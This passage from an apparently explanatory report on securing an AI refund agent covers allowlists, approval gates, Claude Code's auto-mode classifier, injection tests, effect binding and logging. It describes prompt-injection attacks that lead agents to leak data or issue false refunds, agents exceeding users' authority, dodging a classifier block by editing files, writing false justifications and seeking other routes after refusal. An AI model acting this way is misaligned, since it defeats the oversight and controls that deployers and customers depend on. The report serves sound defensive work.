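Content inspection searches outgoing traffic for data that shouldn't leave. McKerchar suggests using the tools that programmers already run to find passwords in code, because they recognise the standard formats of keys. He also suggests an alert for unusually large uploads. Both are good at catching careless theft. But a customer's home address has no distinctive format for the tools to recognise, and an attacker can have the agent disguise the text. Inspection also produces false alarms and creates another system that handles customer data.

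The retailer can prevent image leaks by not loading remote images. It can show staff the agent's notes as plain text and copy any customer photos to its own storage before displaying them. This is less convenient for staff, who have to open links deliberately and may see fewer product pictures. If the retailer allows formatted output, it should clean the text before any of it appears on screen, which is the main lesson of SearchLeak.

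McKerchar objects that strict allowlists conflict with what people want from agents. A research assistant that can visit only ten sites is of little use, and a company with many agents has to maintain many lists. He recommends starting in a logging-only mode to learn what normal traffic looks like. That makes sense for a general assistant. But the retailer knows the refund agent's destinations before the agent starts, so it can block everything else from the first day.

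### What suppliers ship by default

Coding agent suppliers now offer network restrictions as a standard feature, but the default settings differ. The table lists the settings documented at various times in 2026, so deployers should check the defaults in their installed version.

| Product | Network default | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sandbox off; once it is on, each new domain needs approval | Covers only shell commands and the programs they start |
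| Codex on a user's computer | Off in the standard sandbox mode | One configuration setting turns it on |
| Codex in the cloud | Off once the agent starts work | Setup scripts run first, with full internet access |
| GitHub Copilot coding agent | Firewall on, with a recommended allowlist | Leaves out MCP servers and setup steps |
| ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode | Mode off until a user or administrator enables it | Doesn't change network access in Codex |

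OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* is the source for Codex on a user's computer. OpenClaw's sandbox is off on a fresh installation.

Codex's cloud version has the better default of the two that run online, because it gives the agent no internet access until someone turns it on. But a user who does so can choose a preset list of about 70 domains for downloading software, which includes github.com, google.com and npmjs.com. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) advises caution with all three, because strangers can publish or receive content through them. A preset list saves a programmer some trial and error, but it is a poor choice for an agent that handles customer data.

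Lockdown Mode goes further than any of the coding agents' settings. OpenAI announced it for business and institutional customers in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and began offering it to personal accounts in June. Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, and ChatGPT may not display images in its regular answers. OpenAI says it disabled some features entirely because it couldn't give firm guarantees about them.

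OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, describes the mode's limits. The mode doesn't keep injected text out of the conversation, and an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer. It also doesn't guarantee that no data will leak. In managed workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps stay available, and the mode doesn't disable them all automatically. OpenAI advises against allowing an app to write data unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result.

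A refund agent couldn't work under such restrictions, because it has to contact live services. OpenAI's advice on apps is still useful to the retailer, which should check, for each permitted action, who will be able to see what the agent writes.

### Judging a domain before listing it

Most of the questions below come from PromptArmor's guide. The question about forwarding comes from Varonis' advice after SearchLeak, and the one about expiry comes from a 2025 flaw in Salesforce's agent product. Salesforce had left an expired domain on its image allowlist, and researchers registered the domain and received customer data through it.

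1. Does the agent need this destination for its job? If not, leave it out.
2. What is the narrowest entry that works? List one exact host, since a wildcard for a cloud provider also admits every other customer's machines.
3. Can a stranger open an account there, publish content or collect responses? If so, restrict the agent to the retailer's account.
4. Will the service accept a request with someone else's key? If so, the proxy has to insert the key itself.
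5. Will the service fetch or forward to an address that the request supplies? If so, block that function or reject the domain.
6. Which fields accept free text, and who can read them afterwards? Remove the fields that the job doesn't require.
7. Who controls the domain, and when does its registration expire? Record an owner and a review date for the entry.

The refund agent needs to send data to five destinations. The table assumes a typical service of each kind, so the retailer would have to confirm the answers with its own suppliers.

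| Destination | Main concern | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Anyone can have an account, as in the Cowork case | One host and only the function that runs the model; the proxy inserts the retailer's key |
| Mail service | It can deliver any text to any address | The retailer's account only; the case system supplies the recipient; plain text |
| Order database | It holds every customer's records | Internal address, read-only |
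| Payment service | Other merchants have accounts, and refunds may carry a note | The refund function only; the checking service holds the key; no note field |
| Courier's tracking page | A tracking number could carry other text | One path, read requests only; the number comes from the order record |

The agent doesn't need a shell, a browser or a general fetch tool, so the retailer should leave them out. This removes several routes for sending data out, and the business loses nothing. The network administrator then has to secure the remaining tools, the model connection and the staff's screens.

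The model provider's entry deserves more thought than it usually gets, because the provider receives everything in the agent's context by design, including the customer's email and the order record. The filter can keep that data out of other accounts at the provider, but it can't limit what the provider itself receives. The retailer has to address this in its contract with the provider and by keeping unnecessary details out of the context.

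The mail service remains the hardest case, because the agent's job is to write to strangers. Suppose an attacker orders a cheap item, emails support, and injects text that makes the agent include another customer's address in its reply. The mail service is on the allowlist and the recipient is the verified customer who opened the case, so both checks pass. Content inspection might miss the address, since replies about deliveries often contain one. The retailer can prevent this leak by having the order lookup return only the orders of the customer who opened the case, so that the agent has no other customer's address to send.

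## Approval by a person or a second model

No check described so far would stop the refund for the $150 coat that a customer falsely reported as undelivered, because that requires judging whether her claim is believable. An approval gate holds the refund until a member of staff or a second model has made that judgement.

Such gates are common. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent runs. A gate needs four things to work:

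1. The right actions reach it. If staff must approve refunds but the agent can issue store credit freely, an attacker will ask for store credit.
2. The reviewer sees the true effect, meaning the order and amount that the payment service will receive. The agent's description of them isn't enough.
3. The reviewer judges well, including on the fiftieth request of the day.
4. The system executes exactly what the reviewer approved. An approval for $15 must not release $150.

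Most evidence on how well gates meet these conditions comes from coding agents, which may ask users to approve dozens or hundreds of commands a day.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the work plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

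The gap suggests that people review plans more carefully, but neither figure measures care directly. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a safe plan because they wanted a different design. Users' settings are clearer evidence that many want fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

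Independent researchers found a similar pattern in ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people across 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and delivery pressure more than trust. A long run of approvals is therefore not a good reason to remove the approval step.

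### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

For Anthropic's main experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding exercise. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, but approval had no other effect.

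Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, a second model that reviews actions in place of the user, and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

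Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands, a miss rate of 11.0%. If a person had also reviewed every command and either of them could block it, 110 would still have got through, a miss rate of 10.4%. If the two had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of 6. The commands that the classifier missed were probably also hard for people to recognise.

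The result is far worse if the person can overrule the classifier. If both must object to block a command, they block 137 and let 916 through. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because people would probably look harder at a request that carried a warning. Even so, a deployer shouldn't turn a classifier's refusals into ordinary prompts with an "approve" button.

Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default for several plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs, and some may have approved it for that reason. The announcement doesn't list the commands or give the number of harmless ones the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. That number matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.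 The decline in human attention is credible because the code review study found something similar, but the rates may not apply to staff who review refunds.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

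In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that the classifier missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He would still prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### How the classifier works

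Auto mode allows many actions without consulting the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that only read data run without a check, as do specific actions the user has already allowed. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because programmers can review them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, goes to the classifier.

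The classifier works in two stages. A fast first pass outputs only "block" or "allow" and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons through the same information before deciding. The classifier's instructions cover more than 20 kinds of dangerous behaviour, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside, and explain how to judge whether the user authorised the action. When the classifier blocks something, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

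The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic deliberately withholds two other parts of the conversation:

- The agent's own messages, because an agent could write a persuasive but false justification, for example that the user had already approved the action.
- The results of tool calls, because they may contain injected text.

When the agent cancels a job that the user never named, a classifier without access to tool results can't determine whether the agent found the job number in a query or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that also received the agent's messages and the tool results did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. One that received only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

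Injected text can still reach the agent, so a separate detector scans tool results and adds a warning when they look like an attack. In the August version, Anthropic also gave the classifier facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier is now designed never to approve sending secrets or code to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

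This design relies on the user's messages being honest. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call it tested when the instruction came in the user's message. That is reasonable for a programmer working on their own project. But if a retailer copied the design and passed a customer's email to the classifier as the user's message, "please refund my order" would count as authorisation.

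### Why the published miss rates differ

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the full classifier on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the last set could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

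The second pass accounts for many of these misses. The first pass alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions, and a deployer more concerned about misses could choose the stricter setting.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier after seeing some of the successful attacks, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks alone, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12%, it would now be about 8%, so the improvement doesn't seem limited to the attacks Anthropic had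 studied. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) calls the project a pilot and gives no miss rates, so these figures come from Anthropic alone.

The highest published miss rate is 81%, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's general intention was clear but the exact target or scope often wasn't. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" when some of the matching jobs belonged to colleagues. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond the user's authority, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

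Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder. In one case, the classifier blocked a command to cancel someone else's job, but no check ran when the agent removed the same job by editing one of these files. Among the actions it did evaluate, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

The table puts these results side by side.

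| Test | Harmful actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its task | 17% |
| Apollo's retest, reported by Anthropic | Artificial attacks inserted into coding sessions | 7% |
| Anthropic's tester study | A clearly dangerous command, shown 1,053 times | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier evaluated | 91 actions beyond an often vague request | 70.3% |
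| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 actions beyond an often vague request | 81.0% |

The rates differ mainly because the researchers tested different kinds of harm. A command that sends passwords to a stranger looks dangerous by itself, while one that cancels a single job looks routine. Whether cancelling the job is harmful depends on who owns it, which the classifier often can't know because it doesn't receive tool results. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, and they say their result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They also counted actions that bypassed the classifier and tested an older version than the one in the August study.

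The study tested only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran each task only once, and replaced the real tools with imitations. It stored the records of jobs and services in the project folder, which made file edits an easy alternative. None of the tasks involved prompt injection. The study is still the most relevant one for a refund agent, because a dishonest refund also looks routine and depends on facts outside the call.

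It also shows why the actions that need approval have to reach the gate. The best place for the retailer's gate is the checking service that holds the payment key, because every refund then has to go through it.

### The injection test for Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic commissioned a separate test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. The researchers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and counted an attack as successful only if it would have led to irreversible harm such as fraud or data theft. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a comparable approval mode.

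These attack success rates depend on the model's own resistance as well as on the gate. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, attacks succeeded against the Claude models in an average of 0.09% of attempts. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if all three models faced the full set. The classifier had almost nothing left to stop, so the zero is weak evidence of how well it works. The Codex result is better evidence of a gate's value. Without Auto-review, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts, and the approval mode prevented more than two-thirds of those successes.

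Ten runs of one scenario also aren't ten independent tests. Zero successes in 72 independent scenarios would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 4%. The attacks were written against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported on 26 August that an attack outside the 72 scenarios succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs.

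Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March it described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure." According to its documentation, rules that deny an action or require the user's approval take effect before the classifier, so an administrator can require a person's approval for chosen actions and leave the rest to the second model.

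### Showing the reviewer the true effect

A reviewer can't judge an effect that the approval prompt doesn't show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed the command but not what it would do to the files. In another 80, the user had turned on automatic approval.

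*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests what a better display can achieve. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

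The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four displays. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact argument values added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's original instruction and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
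| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display shows the combined effect in one place, for example that the attachment comes from full invoice records and will go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging them around the consequence added an estimated 8 percentage points or so, but the uncertainty range includes zero. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and half of what they saw was malicious. Staff who meet a dishonest request once a week would probably be less alert.

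The display also has to come from code that the agent can't influence. If the agent writes the text on the approval screen, an injection can change that text too. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers. In one case, an agent asked to email a report to the user's boss added a hidden recipient and left it out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a card that separate code had built from the actual call. Across the whole test, the models caught 30% of attacks with the agent's description and 98% with the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

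Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a similar card for agents that operate a web browser, described in *The Verifiable Action Card*. Trusted code reads the real recipient, amount and destination from the pending action and shows them in a part of the browser that a web page can't alter. In 24 scenarios, attack success fell from at least 68% to zero with every model, and the agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. The approver was simulated, so this study, like the test with language models, shows that a card can contain the information needed for a good decision but not how often a tired person would read it.

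Some effects are visible only when an action runs. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs a command in a sandbox and reports what changed. In one case, the agent proposed exactly the command the user had asked for, but the program also overwrote a source file. The report showed the lost code, and the approving model blocked the command. The median decision took 3.2 seconds. The retailer doesn't need a trial run, because code can work out a refund's effect from the tool call and the order record.

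### Binding the approval to the effect

Approval gives little protection if the action can change afterwards, even when the approver saw accurate information and decided correctly. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents. The action could change between approval and execution in four of the eight runtimes where they could measure this.

Online payments raised the same problem earlier. European rules require that the code a customer enters to confirm a remote payment be linked to the amount and the payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid. Effect binding applies this idea to agents. In the design that Kodathala and colleagues built, it works as follows:

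1. A gateway on a separate machine receives the tool call and writes its complete effect, Δ, in a standard format. Δ includes every argument value but none of the agent's explanation.
2. The gateway computes a fingerprint, h = H(Δ), where H is a standard hash function. Changing any value in Δ produces a different fingerprint.
3. The gateway builds the approval card from Δ. The agent's explanation may appear on it only in a box marked as untrusted.
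4. The reviewer approves, and their phone signs a message that includes h.
5. The gateway executes the stored call once, before the approval expires. It refuses any call with a different fingerprint.

If the reviewer approves $15 and the agent then submits $150, the new call has a different fingerprint, so it needs a new approval. The signature also leaves a record that others can check. Kodathala and colleagues verified the binding and single-use properties with a tool for analysing security protocols, under assumptions they list.

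In their tests, they also found that a separate phone offered no measurable advantage over a confirmation screen built by trusted code on the agent's machine. The retailer could therefore use its staff's existing case system if the agent can't change the approval screen and has no staff login. The design offered limited protection against large numbers of requests. When they simulated an agent that flooded a human reviewer with requests, it still obtained approval in 45% to 60% of trials.

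For refunds, the checking service should run its fixed rules again just before payment. A colleague might have refunded the same order while the request was waiting, so a refund that was within the order's limit when it was approved could now exceed it.

### Fewer and weightier decisions

Reviewers have limited attention, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes from a model of fatigue that sending them every risky action can be less safe than sending fewer. Sending fewer helps only if the actions that matter are still included, so the deployer has to choose deliberately which actions to send.

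With plan-level approval, the reviewer decides once on a whole piece of work. The refund agent could submit one proposal for the coat, with a $150 refund, no request for the item's return, and the text of the reply. Reviewing these together is a more meaningful decision than answering three separate prompts. Code must then check each later call against the approved proposal, or the agent could depart from it. The plan itself may also serve the attacker, because the agent has read the customer's email before proposing it.

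Refusals need a rule as well. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way when someone denies permission. A programmer may want that, but a retailer doesn't want an agent to respond to a refused $150 refund by requesting two $75 refunds. Once a reviewer refuses a refund, the order should stay closed to the agent until a person reopens it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests several ways to keep reviewers effective. Managers can schedule reviews for times when people are alert and plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They can also separate roles so that nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving. A support worker whose bonus depends on closing cases quickly has a reason to approve every refund, so the retailer should change the bonus or have someone else review the refunds.

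### Which refunds need approval

Approval should come after the fixed rules and shouldn't be able to override them. The $900 camera refund therefore never appears as a request that a tired reviewer could approve with a click. Staff can still handle it through their ordinary process.

Of the refunds the rules allow, a person should review the larger ones and any that depend on a claim the retailer's records can't confirm. The table divides the 300 daily refunds on that basis, counting each refund once. The numbers are assumptions, which the retailer should replace with counts from its own records.

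| Proposed refund | Assumed number a day | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 | 30 | Reviewer |
| $100 or less, reported as undelivered, with no confirmation from the courier | 15 | Reviewer |
| $100 or less, from a customer who had another refund in the past 90 days | 10 | Reviewer |
| Random sample of the remaining refunds | 5 | Reviewer |
| All others | 240 | Fixed rules only |

This gives 60 approvals a day. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study needed 33 seconds with the best display, and at that speed the 60 approvals would take about half an hour. A reviewer who checks the courier's record or asks for a photo might need three minutes per case, or three hours in total. Reviewing all 300 refunds this way would take 15 hours, and even a 33-second check of every reply to 2,000 emails would take more than 18. Testers in Anthropic's study did worst after 50 prompts, and two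 people sharing the 60 cases would each see only 30. But those testers also missed most dangerous commands early in a session, so keeping the queue short isn't enough to make reviewers careful.

The approval card should show the item, the amount paid, earlier refunds, the courier's record, and the reason the case needs review, all taken from the retailer's own systems. It should also show the customer's email, in a box marked as unverified, because the reviewer has to judge the claim. The reviewer needs time and authority to ask the customer for evidence, since otherwise they only see what the code has already checked. If nobody decides within a set time, the refund should wait, and the agent shouldn't be able to treat silence as approval.

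An attacker may work out that refunds up to $100 go through without review and ask for $95. The random sample will catch few such requests, but it can show whether small dishonest claims are becoming more common. The retailer can also limit the damage with a separate daily cap on unreviewed refunds. Under these assumptions, 240 refunds of at most $100 come to no more than $24,000, well below the overall cap of $60,000.

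A second model could screen those 240 refunds and send suspicious ones to the reviewer. It should receive the proposed refund, the customer's history and a reason chosen from a fixed list, but not the email's text. The retailer can set it to flag even mildly suspicious refunds, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of staff time. If it wrongly flagged 8.5% of refunds, as the first pass of Anthropic's classifier did with ordinary tool calls, it would add about 20 reviews a day. Nobody has published a miss rate for this task, so the retailer should first run the model without letting it delay refunds and compare its flags with what staff find. A reviewer who releases a flagged refund should have to record the evidence for that decision, because the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that Anthropic's classifier blocked.

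## What logs and monitoring show, and what they miss

Some dishonest refunds will get past both the fixed rules and the reviewer, and the retailer then depends on its records. It can use them to alert staff in time to stop an action, to reconstruct an incident afterwards, or to prove who was responsible. A record that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. An alert can be a single line but has to arrive within minutes. Reconstructing an incident can wait a few days but requires the email that started it. Proving responsibility also requires some assurance that nobody changed the record or left part of it out.

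### What to record for one refund

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results and reasoning. It calls for deployers to adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs and set up alerts. The Frontier Model Forum describes the harness as a natural place to log, because an agent's actions pass through it. The retailer's checking service is an even better place, because every refund goes through it and the agent can't edit its files.

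The fields in the table mostly follow *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which lists what an auditor needs to know about each action. The example uses the $150 coat that a customer falsely reported as undelivered.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Case 48213, 3 March, 14:02:07 |
| Source of each input | Email 9917 from the customer (untrusted); order record 77120; courier record, no delivery scan |
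| Identity | Refund agent's own service account; model and instruction versions |
| Proposed call | Refund, order 77120, $150 |
| Policy decision | Policy version 14: within limits, needs a reviewer because it is over $100 |
| Approver | Reviewer's personal login, approved at 14:31, reason "no delivery scan" |
| Result | $150 paid at 14:31:20, with the payment service's reference number |

Many logs would lack some of these entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that a draft internet standard on agent identity has seven minimum audit fields. These include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient. A refund log built to that minimum would have the same entry for a $35 refund as for a $150 one.

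*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that agent logs usually contain inputs, outputs and timings, but less often the agent's reasoning or the permissions that applied to an action. Permissions are easy to record when they are checked but hard to recover later. If the log omits the policy version, an investigator might not be able to tell whether the $200 limit was in force on the day of a loss.

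The agent's reasoning can help an investigator work out where to look, but it can't establish that a customer was owed money, because even saved reasoning may repeat a false claim from the injected email. If the framework didn't save the reasoning, some tools infer it from the agent's inputs and outputs, but Wang and colleagues stress that this produces a reconstruction, not something the agent emitted.

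The retailer should also record failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that queries customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second version. An auditor who saw only the successful email would miss the best sign that something was wrong.

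The retailer has little reason to leave anything in the table out of its log, because storage is cheap. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses 512 bytes per event as an illustration. At that size, if each of the 2,000 daily emails produced five events, the log would grow by about 5 MB a day, or under 2 GB a year.

### What testers and customers found missing

Eykholt and colleagues tested two proprietary agent products in 2025 and found that the logs did not always include the agents' internal steps. Ordinary system logs recorded what the agents did to the computers around them, but the companies rarely used these logs to stop an action in progress, because that would have slowed the agents down.

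One development team had relied on the cloud monitoring that already protected its other applications. That monitoring also missed the testers' attacks, because the malicious activity came from the company's own trusted services instead of outside addresses. Two products are too few to show how common these gaps are, and several projects were already building logging tools for agents at the time. But any company that adds an agent to an existing system could easily assume that its current monitoring will cover the agent too.

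A company that buys a finished agent has to find out whether the agent's activity reaches its audit logs, and the answer can change quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Claude Cowork activity appeared in neither the audit logs nor the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. Anthropic told customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

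By August, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* had announced a beta version for Enterprise customers that returns prompts, responses and tool calls in one record per session. The beta excludes Claude Code on the web and any session that runs through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. The exported audit logs still contain much less. They go back 180 days and identify chats and projects without including their titles or content, according to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*.

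Companies can also have Cowork send events to their own security systems through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes an event for every tool call and a shared identifier that links all the events from one prompt. The events also distinguish actions a person approved from those that existing permissions allowed. Cowork sends no events until an administrator configures a destination, and current versions leave out prompts, responses and tool inputs by default. An investigator could therefore see that a tool ran but not what it sent or to whom. An administrator can include this content for sessions started in the desktop app, but sessions started on the web or a phone send only metadata.

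These settings have to be right before an incident. Anthropic's *Visibility* warns administrators that if they turn recording on after staff have started using Claude, nobody can add the missing records later.

None of this helps a retailer that builds its own agent on a free framework. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) explains that the model provider logs such an agent's calls to the model, while the retailer's own systems log its tool calls. Some providers let business customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs entirely, which is good for privacy but may leave the provider with no records to share after a fraud. The retailer should therefore keep whatever records it would need for an investigation.

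### Why an injected refund looks like work

The coat refund used the right credentials, a permitted tool and a normal amount. A legitimate refund for a lost coat would produce the same tool call, so no monitor could distinguish them from the call alone.

Monitors that look at a whole sequence of actions can mistake routine work for an attack. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a model trained to recognise hijacked agents by what they do over time. The model raised 14 false alarms in its test, 12 of them with more than 99% confidence. Some involved routine security patches, clean-up commands and log inspection, actions an intruder might also take.

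Patterns across many cases are easier to find. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes monitoring that learns an agent's usual tool calls and argument values and flags departures from them. The refund agent normally pays out on about 15% of emails. Staff would have good reason to investigate if that rose to 25% one afternoon, or if several customers sent the same odd paragraph, but a single false claim for one coat would cause neither.

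Network and system logs also don't contain the text that caused the action. The retailer's network log would show an encrypted connection to the payment service at 14:31, and the payment service's log would show a properly authenticated refund. An investigator with only those two logs could establish that $150 left the account but couldn't connect the refund to the email.

*APTInvestBench* (2026) gives some idea of how much network logs leave out, although it deals with conventional intrusions. Records from both the network and the individual computers supported 97.3% of the attackers' actions that the researchers examined. Records from the computers alone supported 85.3%, and network records alone supported only 37.3%.

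An agent's own log, by contrast, may contain the email and the tool call but miss what a program did after the agent started it. Wang and colleagues found that most logging methods run inside the agent's software, a smaller number monitor it from outside, and only a few do both. The retailer's task is simpler because the refund agent can't run programs. The retailer can put the case number in every record and store the payment service's reference number next to it, so an investigator can follow one refund from the email to the bank.

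### How many alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a large company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose also that its monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless calls and misses 17% of harmful ones, the rates Anthropic reported for its auto mode classifier in March 2026. The monitor would then produce about 4,000 false alerts a day and about 8 correct ones.

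- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000
- True alerts: 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8

About one alert in 480 is real. In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful calls the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the chance that an alert is real is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Here *p* is 0.00001, so about 0.2% of alerts are real. At three minutes per alert, staff would need 200 hours a day to read them all. A monitor that caught every attack would raise the number of true alerts from 8 to 10 but still produce the 4,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 120,000 harmless calls.

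The refund agent is much smaller. Its 2,000 emails a day lead to roughly 2,000 order lookups, 2,000 replies and 300 refunds. At the same 0.4% rate, these actions would produce about 17 false alerts a day, which one person could review in under an hour. Nearly all alerts would still be false, and the reviewer would probably become less careful over time, but the retailer could have someone read every alert.

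That estimate depends on a false-alarm rate measured on programmers' work at Anthropic. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, shows that such a rate can be a poor guide to other kinds of work. Liu ran 15 injection detectors on 1,533 harmless tool results from simulated retail and airline customer service. ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9% of them, a detector from Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7%, and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none. At these rates, the retailer's 2,000 daily order lookups would produce about 1,340 false alerts a day with ProtectAI v2, 14 with the Horizon-Labs detector, and none with either version of Prompt Guard 2.

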